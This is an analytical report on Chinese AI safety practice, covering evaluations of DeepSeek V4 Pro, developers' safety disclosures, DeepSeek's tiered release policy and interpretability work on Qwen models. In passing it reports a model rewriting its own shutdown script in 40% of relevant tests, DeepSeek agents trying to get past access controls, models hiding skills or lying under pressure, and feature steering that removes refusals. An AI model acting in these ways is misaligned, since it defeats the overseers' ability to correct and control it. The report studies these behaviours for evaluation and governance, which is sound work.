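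CAISI evaluated V4 Pro's capability and cost, but did not test whether the model would refuse a harmful request or resist being shut down. Its estimate of an eight-month lag therefore does not measure the model's safeguards.

### How independent are the testers?

All of these evaluators have their own interests. Shanghai AI Laboratory has state backing and trains the InternLM models, which appear on neither of its lists of tested models. It may have left them out to avoid evaluating its own work, but readers have no comparable results for them. Because the laboratory chose the models itself, companies have no reason to pay it for a good result.

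Concordia AI's agreement with DeepSeek fixed the fee and prevented DeepSeek from suppressing a bad result, which addresses the most obvious dangers of a paid evaluation. But a consultancy hoping for more commissions still has a reason not to embarrass its customers. The published findings don't seem slanted in DeepSeek's favour, though, since they include a figure for shutdown scripts that a company buying publicity would probably not have wanted.

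Concordia AI also has ties to Zhipu. Three Zhipu employees are among the eight contributors to the open-weight framework, which cites the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. That same month, Concordia AI used GLM-5.3 as one of the models it compared with DeepSeek's. Nothing suggests that these ties affected the scores, but China has few specialists in this kind of testing, so they will often evaluate one partner against another.

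The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has fewer commercial ties. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating frontier risks, lists affiliations with the institute, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and three other Chinese institutions, none of which is a major model developer. Publicly funded researchers can face a different pressure if their results reflect badly on a national success story. The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2025 that Chinese leaders had signalled concern about AI safety but prioritized innovation and economic growth.

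CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China and might favor a finding that Chinese models lag. To limit bias, CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks before it saw the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly. Its private tests guard against the possibility that a model was trained on the questions, but outsiders can't check them.

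#### What each could see

CAISI ran V4 Pro's weights on computers that it controlled. DeepSeek couldn't observe the tests, and CAISI knew exactly which model it was testing.

An evaluator who uses a developer's API has to trust the developer more, because the model name in a request doesn't guarantee which model will answer. For example, The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) reported that from 14 September DeepSeek would answer requests for V4 Pro with a smaller model, V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek announced this change, and there is no sign that it affected Concordia AI's results.

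Because of the change, DeepSeek had apparently already withdrawn the model from its own service when the assessment came out in late November. People who had downloaded the weights could still use the findings, and DeepSeek could use them for its next model, but they came three months too late to affect the release of this one. Tencent, by contrast, had the safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI test its Hy4 model before release in November, according to Stan.

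API tests also can't show what an open-weight model could do after someone retrains it. Tse and colleagues therefore call for audits with full access to the weights, and for tests of what the model can do after hostile fine-tuning. Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro did not meet that standard. Testing without guardrails was a step towards it, but the safety training was still in place. The finding that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below the state of the art therefore applies to the model as DeepSeek trained it, and a modified copy might be more capable.

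Access to a company can matter as much as access to a model. METR, an American evaluator, has begun to regularly assess the risks from all of a company's AI systems. METR says in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that the depth of its access let it reach a conclusion about risk with fewer caveats than in its earlier work. For risks from misaligned models, it considers these regular assessments more promising than testing each model at release. A similar arrangement with DeepSeek could cover unreleased models that the company uses internally.

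## What do Chinese labs disclose and promise when they release a model?

Outside testers have examined only some Chinese models, often months after release. Anyone who wants to know how safe the others are has to rely on the developers' own technical reports or model cards, the short descriptions that accompany downloadable models.

### Safety results for 31 of 857 releases

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis published its count of how often Chinese developers disclose safety results. The researchers reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review, the nine developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. The published figures divide the releases into four groups:

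| What the researchers found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result, but only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

A result counted only if it was a finding about a specific model, such as how often the model gives harmful answers or is successfully jailbroken. A statement that the developer had trained the model to be safe was not enough. DeepSeek's public page on its training methods mentions safety assessments and red-team tests but gives no results, so it wouldn't qualify.

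The timing of safety results matters most for open-weight models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published detailed safety results in *Nature* that September. People choosing a model after that could use the results, but those who downloaded R1 in the first eight months had to choose without them. The paper also came too late for readers to press DeepSeek to fix the weights before release.

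The 3.6% figure has some weaknesses. The total of 857 includes variants of the same model, and a developer may test only one of them. Suppose a company releases its only model family in five sizes, each in a base and an assistant version, and publishes safety results for just the largest assistant. It would count as disclosing results for one release in ten, even though it disclosed results for its only model family. The count also gives every release the same weight, so Alibaba's experimental Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, which has published safety results, counts as much as a flagship model that millions of people use. The total also goes back to 2021, so it includes models from before the chatbot boom, when developers had less reason to run safety tests.

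These problems affect the percentages more than the basic finding. Nine results can cover at most nine model families, so even if the 857 releases belonged to only 100 families, no more than 9% of families would have had a result at launch.

A model may have been tested even if its results are missing. In July 2025 CAICT released evaluations of 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk and nine as medium risk. According to ChinAI, CAICT's tests have found high risks, but most of the reported results are anonymised. A hospital choosing between Qwen and Zhipu's GLM would therefore know that CAICT had tested both, but might not be able to find out which did better.

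### Two launch reports compared

SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so its figures can't show whether they disclose less than Western ones. Comparing individual reports gives some idea. The table shows what the main reports on DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet contained at launch. Both are reasoning models, and they came out five weeks apart in early 2025.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
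|---|---|---|
| Weights | Open | Closed |
| Safety training | Describes a stage of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness | Describes training for harmlessness |
| Refusals | Mentions that safety training made the model decline some factual questions | Reports 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor in standard mode |
| Hidden malicious instructions | No results | 74% of attacks blocked without extra safeguards, 88% with them |
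| Dangerous capabilities | No results | Tests on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous work |
| Reason for release | Not linked to a risk assessment | Explains why Anthropic's second-lowest level of safeguards was enough |

The result in the R1 report most closely connected with safety is a drop in accuracy that DeepSeek attributed to safety training. R1 answered 63.7% of a set of short Chinese factual questions correctly, and DeepSeek wrote that it would have scored over 70% without the safety training, which made it refuse some of them. This is arguably a published finding about refusals, but it doesn't measure how often R1 would help someone do harm. DeepSeek measured that in the later paper.

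Anthropic's report is much more useful to someone worried about misuse, although Anthropic chose the tests and wrote the conclusions itself. The gap is also awkward because DeepSeek could no longer change the copies of R1 that people had downloaded, while Anthropic could still add a filter to Claude after launch.

One pair of reports can't represent two industries, and Western companies sometimes publish late too. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Any safety results in that card would count as published after launch under SemiAnalysis's rule.

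A company can also disclose information that has little to do with what its model might do. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes DeepSeek's privacy policy in an answer about how the company handles personal data. The policy says that DeepSeek estimates users' locations from their IP addresses to detect unusual logins. This is useful to a customer, but it wouldn't help anyone judge whether the model could write malicious software.

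### Promises that are hard to check

The 17 Chinese companies that signed the December 2024 safety pledge promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, red-team their models and be more open about their safety work. SemiAnalysis's count includes at least four of them, but it is a total since 2021, so it can't show whether they disclosed more after signing. Even if all 31 results had appeared since the pledge, most releases would still have none.

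It is hard to tell when a company has broken a promise to be more open. A developer that publishes one page about its red team has become more open, even if the page contains no findings. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu, made more specific commitments. They agreed to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable, publish how they would manage it, and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. Outsiders can at least look for these thresholds in what a company publishes.

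Zhipu went beyond promises in September 2026 by releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. A staged release gives a developer time to see how people misuse a model while the developer can still add safeguards or stop the release. But this works only if the developer is willing to change the next stage based on what it learns.

Moonshot, which releases its Kimi models openly, has set limits on using them for cyberattacks. These limits can work on Moonshot's own service, where it can refuse requests or close accounts. Moonshot can also forbid cyberattacks in the licence for downloaded copies, but a licence is unlikely to deter criminals.

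ByteDance's new department for AI data and safety commits the company to even less, since its reported tasks are all about training data.

### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek made a more detailed promise on 3 December 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of its AI systemic risk management policy. Systemic risks are what other developers often call frontier risks. National Business Daily's *DeepSeek Publishes AI Systemic Risk Management Policy* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the most advanced general-purpose models may already have the potential to cause such harm. In April, the overview on DeepSeek's *Transparency* page listed its models with their release dates, technical reports and model cards. The summary, published in the same part of the website, describes how the company will decide whether to release a model.

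The procedure has six main steps:

1. **Separate the two kinds of release.** DeepSeek assesses a hosted service, such as its website or API, separately from a release of weights. As ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains, approval for the first doesn't carry over to the second.
2. **Test the model in four domains.** These are cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. ifeng Technology's *DeepSeek Publishes AI Systemic Risk Policy* (2026) lists three kinds of test, which measure what the model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the safeguards work. Any model that DeepSeek plans to release openly must go through the tests without the guardrails of the hosted service.
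3. **Compare it with other models.** In each domain, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading models available only through controlled channels such as an API. The result is one of three tiers, L1, L2 or L3.
4. **Apply the conditions for that tier.** Higher tiers require more analysis and stronger safeguards.
5. **Decide.** An ethics committee has to approve the open release of any model that reaches L2 or L3. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.
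6. **Tell users.** DeepSeek promises a statement in its model cards.

Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek Publishes AI Risk Management Policy, Strongest Models to Face Stricter Open-Source Review*, describes the tiers in the most detail:

| Tier | Capability in the domain | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessments |
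| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | DeepSeek also does a red-line analysis and strictly applies safeguards, and the committee approves |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | The red-line analysis also has to show a sufficient margin of safety, which DeepSeek records internally, and the committee approves |

In a red-line analysis, evaluators assess how close the model comes to an outcome that nobody should accept. DeepSeek takes its red-line categories from version 2.0 of the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. The framework has five areas to DeepSeek's four because it treats biology and chemistry separately.

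The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. The measures of April 2026 require Chinese companies to set up ethics committees, so DeepSeek probably needed this committee anyway and gave it a power the measures don't require. Together, the members should have most of the knowledge the committee needs, but some may have spent months building the model, and others may be responsible for selling it.

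#### One model with an unusual talent

Suppose DeepSeek has a new model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. These are its scores out of 100 on the company's tests, along with those of its rivals:

| Domain | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 81 | 70 | 80 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 52 | 60 | 75 | L1 |
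| Harmful manipulation | 40 | 48 | 55 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 35 | 44 | 58 | L1 |

The new model averages 52, while the strongest open-weight model averages 55.5. If DeepSeek went by averages, the new model would be in L1. DeepSeek's policy instead sets a tier for each domain, which avoids a weakness that averages share with China's filing standard. Nobody can download the model without its hacking skills, so the L3 conditions for cyberattacks effectively apply to the whole model.

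DeepSeek could still offer the model on its website if the separate assessment for hosted services went well. There it could filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and suspend accounts.

To release the weights, the lab would need the red-line analysis. Suppose the red line is breaking into a well-defended company without human help. Testers turn off the guardrails and have the model attack 20 well-defended practice networks. It doesn't fully break into any of them, but it reaches the last obstacle in six.

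The committee must now decide whether this margin is sufficient. One member points out that the model failed all 20 times. Another replies that a criminal could run it thousands of times, or give it better tools next year. Both are right, and the committee can't use the tier to resolve their disagreement.

If the committee isn't satisfied, DeepSeek could try to remove the capability. Suppose more training lowers the cyberattack score from 81 to 66. The model is then below the strongest open-weight model in every domain, so it moves to L1 and needs only the ordinary assessments. DeepSeek would have good reason to check whether a little fine-tuning could bring the skill back, because the model might only have learned to hide the skill or refuse the work.

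#### What the tiers leave to judgement

Which open-weight model is "strongest" depends on the test, as the top model on one test of cyberattacks may come third on another. DeepSeek therefore has to choose the tests before it can choose the rival. Small differences also matter more near a boundary. In the example, the new model would have been in L2 if it had scored two points lower, and a gap of two points could easily be due to chance.

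The definitions could contradict each other. If the best open-weight model in some domain overtook the best closed one, a new model that fell between them would count as L1 because it is below the best open model, and as L3 because it is above the best closed one. DeepSeek would have to decide which rule takes precedence.

Outsiders may never see how DeepSeek makes such decisions, because it records the margin for an L3 release internally and has published only a summary of the policy. For most users, the statement in the model card may be the only evidence about a particular release. Other researchers could repeat the comparison if the statement gave the tier in every domain, the rival models and the main test results, but saying only that the model had passed would add little to what DeepSeek already publishes.

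#### What tier would V4 Pro have been in?

Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published about a week before the policy, found the model's dangerous capabilities to be below those of the best open-weight model in all five areas. If DeepSeek's own tests gave the same result, V4 Pro would fall in the policy's L1 tier in all four domains, and the company could release it openly without the committee's approval.

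Without guardrails, V4 Pro rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases. It would still be rated L1 for loss of control because the tiers measure what a model can do, and V4 Pro is not very good at copying itself or acting in secret.

Liu reports that DeepSeek distinguishes between a model's abilities and its tendencies, for example between a model that can deceive people and one that also tends to do so. The policy includes tests of a model's tendencies, and a bad result could stop an L1 model from passing its ordinary assessments. How bad the result would have to be is crucial for loss of control, where a model's own tendencies may cause the damage.

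Basing the tiers on capability makes more sense for misuse. If a model doesn't tend to write malicious software, that offers little protection once someone can download it and train it to comply. Testing without guardrails matters for the same reason, although it falls short of the tests on retrained models that the framework for open-weight models recommends.

Some coverage makes the policy sound stricter than it is. The ChinaTechNews headline calls the tests "brutal", while IT Home's *DeepSeek Publishes Document on Managing Open-Source AI Risks* (2026) more carefully suggests that the policy might set a bar for the open release of stronger models in future. A model like V4 Pro might need only the ordinary assessments.

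### Relative and absolute thresholds

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies have already released. Many Western frameworks instead describe an ability that would be dangerous no matter who else had it. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "high" level in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares that help with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's new model doesn't change the threshold.

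Suppose DeepSeek's strong hacking model, with its original score of 81, is in L3 and stays unreleased. If another company publishes the weights of a model scoring 88 six months later, DeepSeek's model moves to L1, even though its capabilities haven't changed. Under a threshold like OpenAI's, its level would stay the same.

There is a reasonable argument for DeepSeek's approach. Once criminals can download a model that scores 88, withholding one that scores 81 protects hardly anyone and deprives researchers and businesses of a useful product. It is also much easier to give two models the same test and compare their scores than to determine whether either one is dangerous. Shanghai AI Laboratory couldn't say with confidence whether most of the models it tested in 2025 would help someone make a biological weapon.

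The weaker model can still add to the danger. It may be cheaper to run, work on an ordinary laptop, or have safety training that is easier to remove. A criminal who couldn't afford the hardware for the stronger model might be able to use the weaker one. And if the strongest open-weight model was already too dangerous to release, being slightly weaker doesn't show that a model is safe to release.

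Another worry about relative thresholds is that companies will push one another towards more dangerous releases. The threshold rises only when a company releases a model that would be in L2 or L3, because an L1 model is by definition weaker than something already available. If every developer followed DeepSeek's policy, a committee would have considered each release that raised the threshold. But one developer without such a policy could raise it for all the others, and DeepSeek's rules would then let DeepSeek follow with only the ordinary assessments.

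In practice the two approaches overlap. DeepSeek uses comparisons to decide how closely to examine a model, then applies red lines in L2 and L3 that describe unacceptable outcomes and don't depend on the competition. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly. The approaches differ mainly in how they treat a model that is dangerous but not the best. A fixed threshold can still catch it, while DeepSeek's policy places it in L1, where its safety depends on assessments that the tiers don't define.

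How often DeepSeek will need the higher tiers depends on how its models compare with its competitors'. In the spring of 2026, the US testing centre CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier in general capability. If DeepSeek stays that far behind, it will seldom reach L3, except in a domain where its model is unusually strong. It will probably reach L2 more often, because Chinese developers compete to release the strongest open-weight model, and the one that succeeds is likely to lead in at least one of the four domains.

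Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that DeepSeek applies the tiers to models it has developed but not yet released, but the conditions attached to the tiers mainly concern whether people outside the company may have the weights. A developer's framework reproduced in METR (2025) goes further by requiring the developer to judge the risk acceptable before it continues development or uses a model itself. That framework also bases its safety margins on how uncertain the test results are, which would have helped DeepSeek's committee in the example.

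Internal use matters because a model can do harm even if its weights are never released. DeepSeek's own agents have tried to get past access controls and have crashed parts of its training system. A more capable model could do more damage inside the company.

Some Western companies have recently gone beyond written policies. According to Liu, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January for safety reasons. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, but the delays lost them time in a competitive market. DeepSeek's policy will face a similar test when the committee has to rule on a model that could become the world's best open-weight release, since several committee members have been working towards such a model.

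## How do developers outside the labs use and discuss these tools?

Many developers appear to run Alibaba's guard models, while Qwen-Scope appears to have a much smaller audience, mostly of researchers. Labs usually can't see how people use a model or tool after releasing it, so the evidence comes from download counts, software that supports the tool, projects derived from it and papers.

### What the download counts show

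Hugging Face counted 1,334,225 downloads of Qwen's smallest guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, in the month to 11 June 2026. One of the 14 *Qwen-Scope* sets, for Qwen3.5-2B, had 168 downloads in the month to 24 May, which includes all the time since its release.

The ratio of nearly 8,000 to one exaggerates the difference in interest. A company that runs a guard model in its chatbot service may download it again every time it starts a new server, while a research group needs to download a sparse autoencoder (SAE) only once and can then share copies. The figure of 168 also excludes the other 13 sets, which are counted separately.

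PromptLayer's *Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B*, also in June, lists 3.1 million downloads and only 73 likes for the same guard model. It describes the downloads as a total since release, which could be consistent with 1.3 million in a month. By August, the model's Qwen page on Hugging Face had nine discussion threads. Six proposed edits to the page, one advertised an unrelated model design, and two seem to come from people trying to use the guard, one of whom had met an error. So little discussion of a model with this many downloads suggests that automated systems account for most of the downloads.

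Hugging Face's counter also excludes downloads from other sites. Alibaba Cloud directs users to ModelScope, Alibaba's own model-sharing site, as well as to Hugging Face, and GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site, has copies of the files. Use inside China could therefore be much higher than the counter suggests. Use of EasyEdit, Zhejiang University's toolkit for correcting facts in models, is even harder to count because the code is on GitHub, which shows only a project's maintainers how many times people have copied it.

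### Projects built on the tools

Software support is better evidence than a raw count, because someone had to decide that the tool was worth the work. vLLM's *Qwen/Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B* explains how to run the guard on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Mozilla.ai's guardrail library also includes it, as the library's *Qwen3Guard* page shows. In its Chinese-language announcement, Qwen offers companies a paid Alibaba Cloud guardrail service that runs on Qwen3Guard, though this is commercial use by the company that made the tool.

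Derived copies are weaker evidence of use. AMAImedia, which develops dubbing software, published *Qwen3 8B Guard Gen NOESIS AWQ INT4*, a compressed version of the largest guard. It notes that its dubbing pipeline doesn't use the guard directly and leaves safety filtering to a later phase. Another conversion, Hayanie's *Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B-GGUF*, had six monthly downloads in September 2026. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts a derived model as meaningful only if it has more than five downloads. That threshold is a sensible way to exclude abandoned experiments, but meeting it is very weak evidence that anyone relies on a model.

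American tools soon supported Qwen-Scope. By May 2026, Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* listed the Qwen-Scope SAEs among those researchers can load with SAELens, the library that had inspired Fudan's training software. Neuronpedia, the website for browsing features, also hosts some of the *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries. In June, visitors could look through the stored features for Qwen3.5-2B but couldn't yet run their own text through them.

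One outside project, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, borrows the name and the general idea. It provides an SAE for each of the 64 layers of a newer Qwen model, trained on 110 million tokens of programming text. The project aims to speed up text generation. A small "draft" model can predict several tokens ahead for the large model to check, which is faster than having the large model generate every token itself. The SAEs help choose which of the large model's features to give the draft model. One of the scores for each feature measures how much it improves the drafts. This use is unrelated to safety, but it is close to what Alibaba had in mind when it presented SAEs as development tools.

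### Papers by other groups

Researchers have also begun to test Alibaba's SAEs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which includes six Qwen-Scope SAEs for Qwen3-8B, examines how a few activation vectors that are enormously larger than the rest can distort measures of how well an SAE reconstructs its input. Alibaba filtered out very large activations in training. Anyone can download the SAEs, but Alibaba didn't publish the cut-off it used, so outsiders can't reproduce this step exactly. The researchers instead tried three cut-offs, at 5, 10 and 20 times the median size.

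Other developers have trained their own SAEs. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, which covers assistant versions of Qwen3, adds SAEs for the attention and feed-forward outputs that Qwen-Scope leaves out. In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two Qwen3.5 models to strengthen refusals. They trained on a mix of general text and BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, the Peking University safety datasets, which weren't designed for this use. Their choice fits Google DeepMind's earlier finding that SAEs detect harmful intent better after training on chats.

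*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) uses features from Fudan's Llama Scope to pick safety training examples from a larger pool. The method resembles Alibaba's search for missing safety features, but it selects existing examples instead of writing new ones. The researchers also adapted an SAE to safety text. They found 58,729 safety features with it on one pool, compared with 54,390 with the original Llama Scope.

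A larger set of features may not be a better one. About 45% of the adapted dictionary's 131,072 entries count as safety features, which makes the category very broad. When the researchers instead had a language model pick features from Neuronpedia's written descriptions, only 8,718 remained for the same pool, so what counts as a safety feature evidently depends a great deal on who or what selects it.

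Qwen3Guard has done well in at least one outside comparison. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* tested 14 guards on 79,331 samples of violence, hate speech, self-harm and other harmful content. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard had the highest recall, catching 83.97% of the unsafe samples, while some larger American guards missed up to 75%. But recall doesn't count false alarms, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100%. Part of the benchmark also comes from BeaverTails, a dataset Alibaba had already used in its own tests.

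### The notice on Qwen-Scope

Alibaba's model cards for Qwen-Scope end with a warning. In the card for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the company prohibits using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities" or to make or spread harmful information that violates public order, good morals and "socialist core values", such as pornographic, violent, discriminatory and inflammatory content. Violators automatically lose their authorisation, and the project owner holds the "right of final interpretation".

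The first prohibition is hard to reconcile with Alibaba's own advertising. Alibaba Cloud recommends the SAEs for steering a model's answers, fine-tuning it and reducing repetition. A start-up that used Qwen-Scope to stop its customer-service chatbot from switching into Chinese would be changing a model's behavior for a commercial purpose, which the notice, read literally, might forbid.

Alibaba probably did not mean that, since "interfere" more naturally describes damaging a model or removing its safeguards. Feature-level tools can weaken a model's refusals as well as strengthen them, so the company has an ordinary safety reason for some kind of limit. But the start-up's lawyer would have to rely on Alibaba's goodwill, because Alibaba has reserved the final right to interpret the notice.

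The second prohibition uses the language of Chinese content regulation and may be meant to protect Alibaba if somebody uses its tool to produce politically sensitive text. It creates a difficulty for people who study censorship. A researcher who suppresses a political feature to see what happens has a scientific purpose, but the English wording attaches the exception for science to interference with capabilities. It is unclear whether the exception also covers publishing the altered model's answers.

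The release is open in the everyday sense that anyone can download the weights, and Alibaba Cloud calls it an open-source project. But the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, doesn't accept licences that restrict what people may use software for. The Qwen team released Qwen3Guard under the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which meets that definition. Carlos4869 published the SAEs from the refusal study in *REINS SAE* under the same licence, without a comparable notice.

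Alibaba has kept the wording, which still appeared on a *Qwen-Scope* card on GitCode on 24 November 2026, almost seven months after the release. Alibaba can't watch what people do with SAEs on their own computers, and someone who dislikes the terms can train new SAEs on the same open Qwen models. The notice is more likely to deter a cautious company than a malicious user, which is unfortunate if Alibaba wants developers to build on the tool.

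### How Chinese-language writing presents interpretability

Four pieces published between September 2025 and August 2026 show some of the ways developers outside the labs use and discuss these tools. They are far too few to show what Chinese developers think in general, and two are company or newswire announcements without a named author.

The Qwen team's Chinese announcement of Qwen3Guard, from September 2025, is mainly about safety. Qwen presents the guard as protection for prompts and answers, and also as a way to filter training data or provide a reward in reinforcement learning. But readers can take an interest in a guard without caring how a model works inside.

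The newswire Jinshi covered Alibaba's release of Qwen-Scope as product news. The version on Coinlive, a financial news site, is a short item that gives the number of models, lists steering, data classification, training and evaluation as applications, and doesn't mention safety.

*Alibaba's Qwen‑Scope*, a May 2026 tutorial by Old Zhang's AI Learning, calls the tool a brain-computer interface for Qwen3.5-27B. It covers installation, use, training diagnostics and practical trade-offs, with an emphasis on debugging and control. It slightly oversells the dictionaries by saying that each active feature corresponds to a concept a person can recognise, such as "financial text" or "apologetic tone". Some features do, but many match such concepts much less clearly.

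The longest of the four is a conversation that NetEase Technology published on 28 August 2026 and Sina carried as *AI Interpretability and Alignment* (2026). The interviewer, Yiwen, talks to Aryaman Arora, a doctoral student at Stanford, and starts with an Anthropic experiment. A model answered that an animal that spins webs has eight legs, without writing the word "spider". When the researchers replaced the model's internal concept of a spider with that of an ant, the answer changed to six.

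Arora gives two reasons to want such knowledge. One is trust, because governments regulate aircraft and industrial machinery by understanding how they fail and who is responsible, and Arora thinks they can't yet do this for AI. This is close to the concern about explainability in TC260's Governance Framework, although Arora is speaking from California. The other reason is scientific. Arora recalls that Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, jokingly credited "divine benevolence" when a design worked better for no known reason.

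The conversation includes some criticism of the field. Arora advises doing simple things first, and points out that companies already read a model's written reasoning for suspicious plans in safety audits, which is far easier than explaining all its internal computations. The speakers discuss curiosity and trust much more than debugging a product. They treat Anthropic as a source of interesting results, not as a rival that Chinese labs have to catch. None of the other three pieces is mainly about competing with Anthropic either, which is mildly surprising given how much Chinese and American coverage of new models focuses on who is ahead.

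### Chinese models as test subjects in the West

Chinese and US researchers rely on each other's open models. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) reports that WIRED magazine reviewed more than 5,000 papers from the AI conference NeurIPS. It found that Qwen models played a part in more than 60 papers by US authors, and that Meta's Llama was a key element in more than 100 from Chinese institutions. Most of these papers may not be about interpretability, but that field depends on open weights more than most, because researchers can't study a model's activations through an ordinary chat window.

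Censorship also makes Chinese models more convenient than many others for testing whether a tool finds what it is supposed to find. Researchers know in advance which political subjects a model is likely to avoid, and can check its answers against known facts.

#### A dictionary with a section for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, wanted to find differences between two models without deciding beforehand what to look for. An ordinary crosscoder, the tool that the Fudan group used to compare stages of one model's training, tends to favour features that the models share, because those help it reconstruct every model at once. Their version reserves part of the dictionary for each model:

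rebuilt Qwen vector = shared features + Qwen-only features

rebuilt Llama vector = shared features + Llama-only features

A Qwen-only feature can't help rebuild Llama's activations, so training doesn't push it to become a shared one. In an artificial test with known answers, this design found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than two alternatives did, but it usually raised more false alarms. That tradeoff often suits auditors, because they can check a false alarm but not a concept the tool never showed them.

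The researchers trained the dictionary on 100 million matched pairs of activations from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. They labelled one of the Qwen-only features "CCP alignment", for the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do, and amplifying it produced strongly pro-government statements. Amplifying a Llama feature for American exceptionalism produced claims of US superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect, so it may matter little in Llama's normal answers.

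Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), the two researchers' own summary, reports that the party feature appeared in all five repeated runs and the American feature in four of them. The researchers also found a party feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and took this as confirmation that the method works consistently. But DeepSeek made that model from Qwen3-8B, as the name indicates, so the feature could have come from Alibaba's training and isn't independent evidence about DeepSeek. The researchers caution that their method can't tell whether a company trained a behaviour deliberately or the model picked it up from its data.

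#### Knowing a subject is sensitive and doing something about it

A second study, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), tried to locate censorship inside nine small open-weight models, eight of them Chinese and one from Microsoft. In every model, a linear probe separated 24 questions on sensitive subjects, such as Tibet and Hong Kong, from 24 ordinary ones with 100% accuracy.

That sounds like proof of a built-in censor, but the same kind of probe separated food from technology equally well. It even reached 100% when Frank shuffled the labels at random. With 48 questions and about 4,000 numbers describing each one, a classifier can always find some combination that fits. The better test is to train the probe on five subjects and try it on a sixth. Shuffled labels then give about 50%, the same as guessing, while the real ones give these results:

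| Model | Developer | Accuracy on the subject left out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Alibaba | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Alibaba | 100 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | Zhipu | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 99.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 99.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 97.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 94.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | DeepSeek | 93.8 |

The scores are from each model's best-performing layer, which inflates some of them. Over a range of layers fixed in advance, GLM-4 drops to 78.8% and Phi-4-mini to 83.3%. Phi-4-mini is still the most informative result, because it recognises Chinese political sensitivities about as well as the other models, though Microsoft presumably didn't train it to censor them. A model can therefore recognise a sensitive subject without having been trained to avoid it.

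Frank then removed the direction associated with political sensitivity from four models. Three gave accurate answers, but the fourth often described the wrong historical events, with a fabrication rate of 72%, apparently because its factual knowledge was entangled with the censorship. The direction from one model also didn't work in another. Jiralerspong and Bricken carried a tendency to flatter users over from Llama to Qwen, but only after their dictionary had learned how the two models' activations correspond, so the two results seem compatible.

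Frank's most practical finding is that a model can stop refusing questions and give pro-party answers instead. In one model family, refusals fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while the answers moved to the maximum on a scale of pro-party framing. An audit that counted only refusals would have reported steady improvement. A single AI judge scored the framing, and on a related task the AI judges chose the same category as a human only a little more than half the time, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

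*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) also found that Chinese models deflected, for example by sending the user to official channels, in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Probes may help where the text alone reveals little. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report that their lie-detecting classifiers also catch prominent open-weight models lying under pressure about politically sensitive topics.

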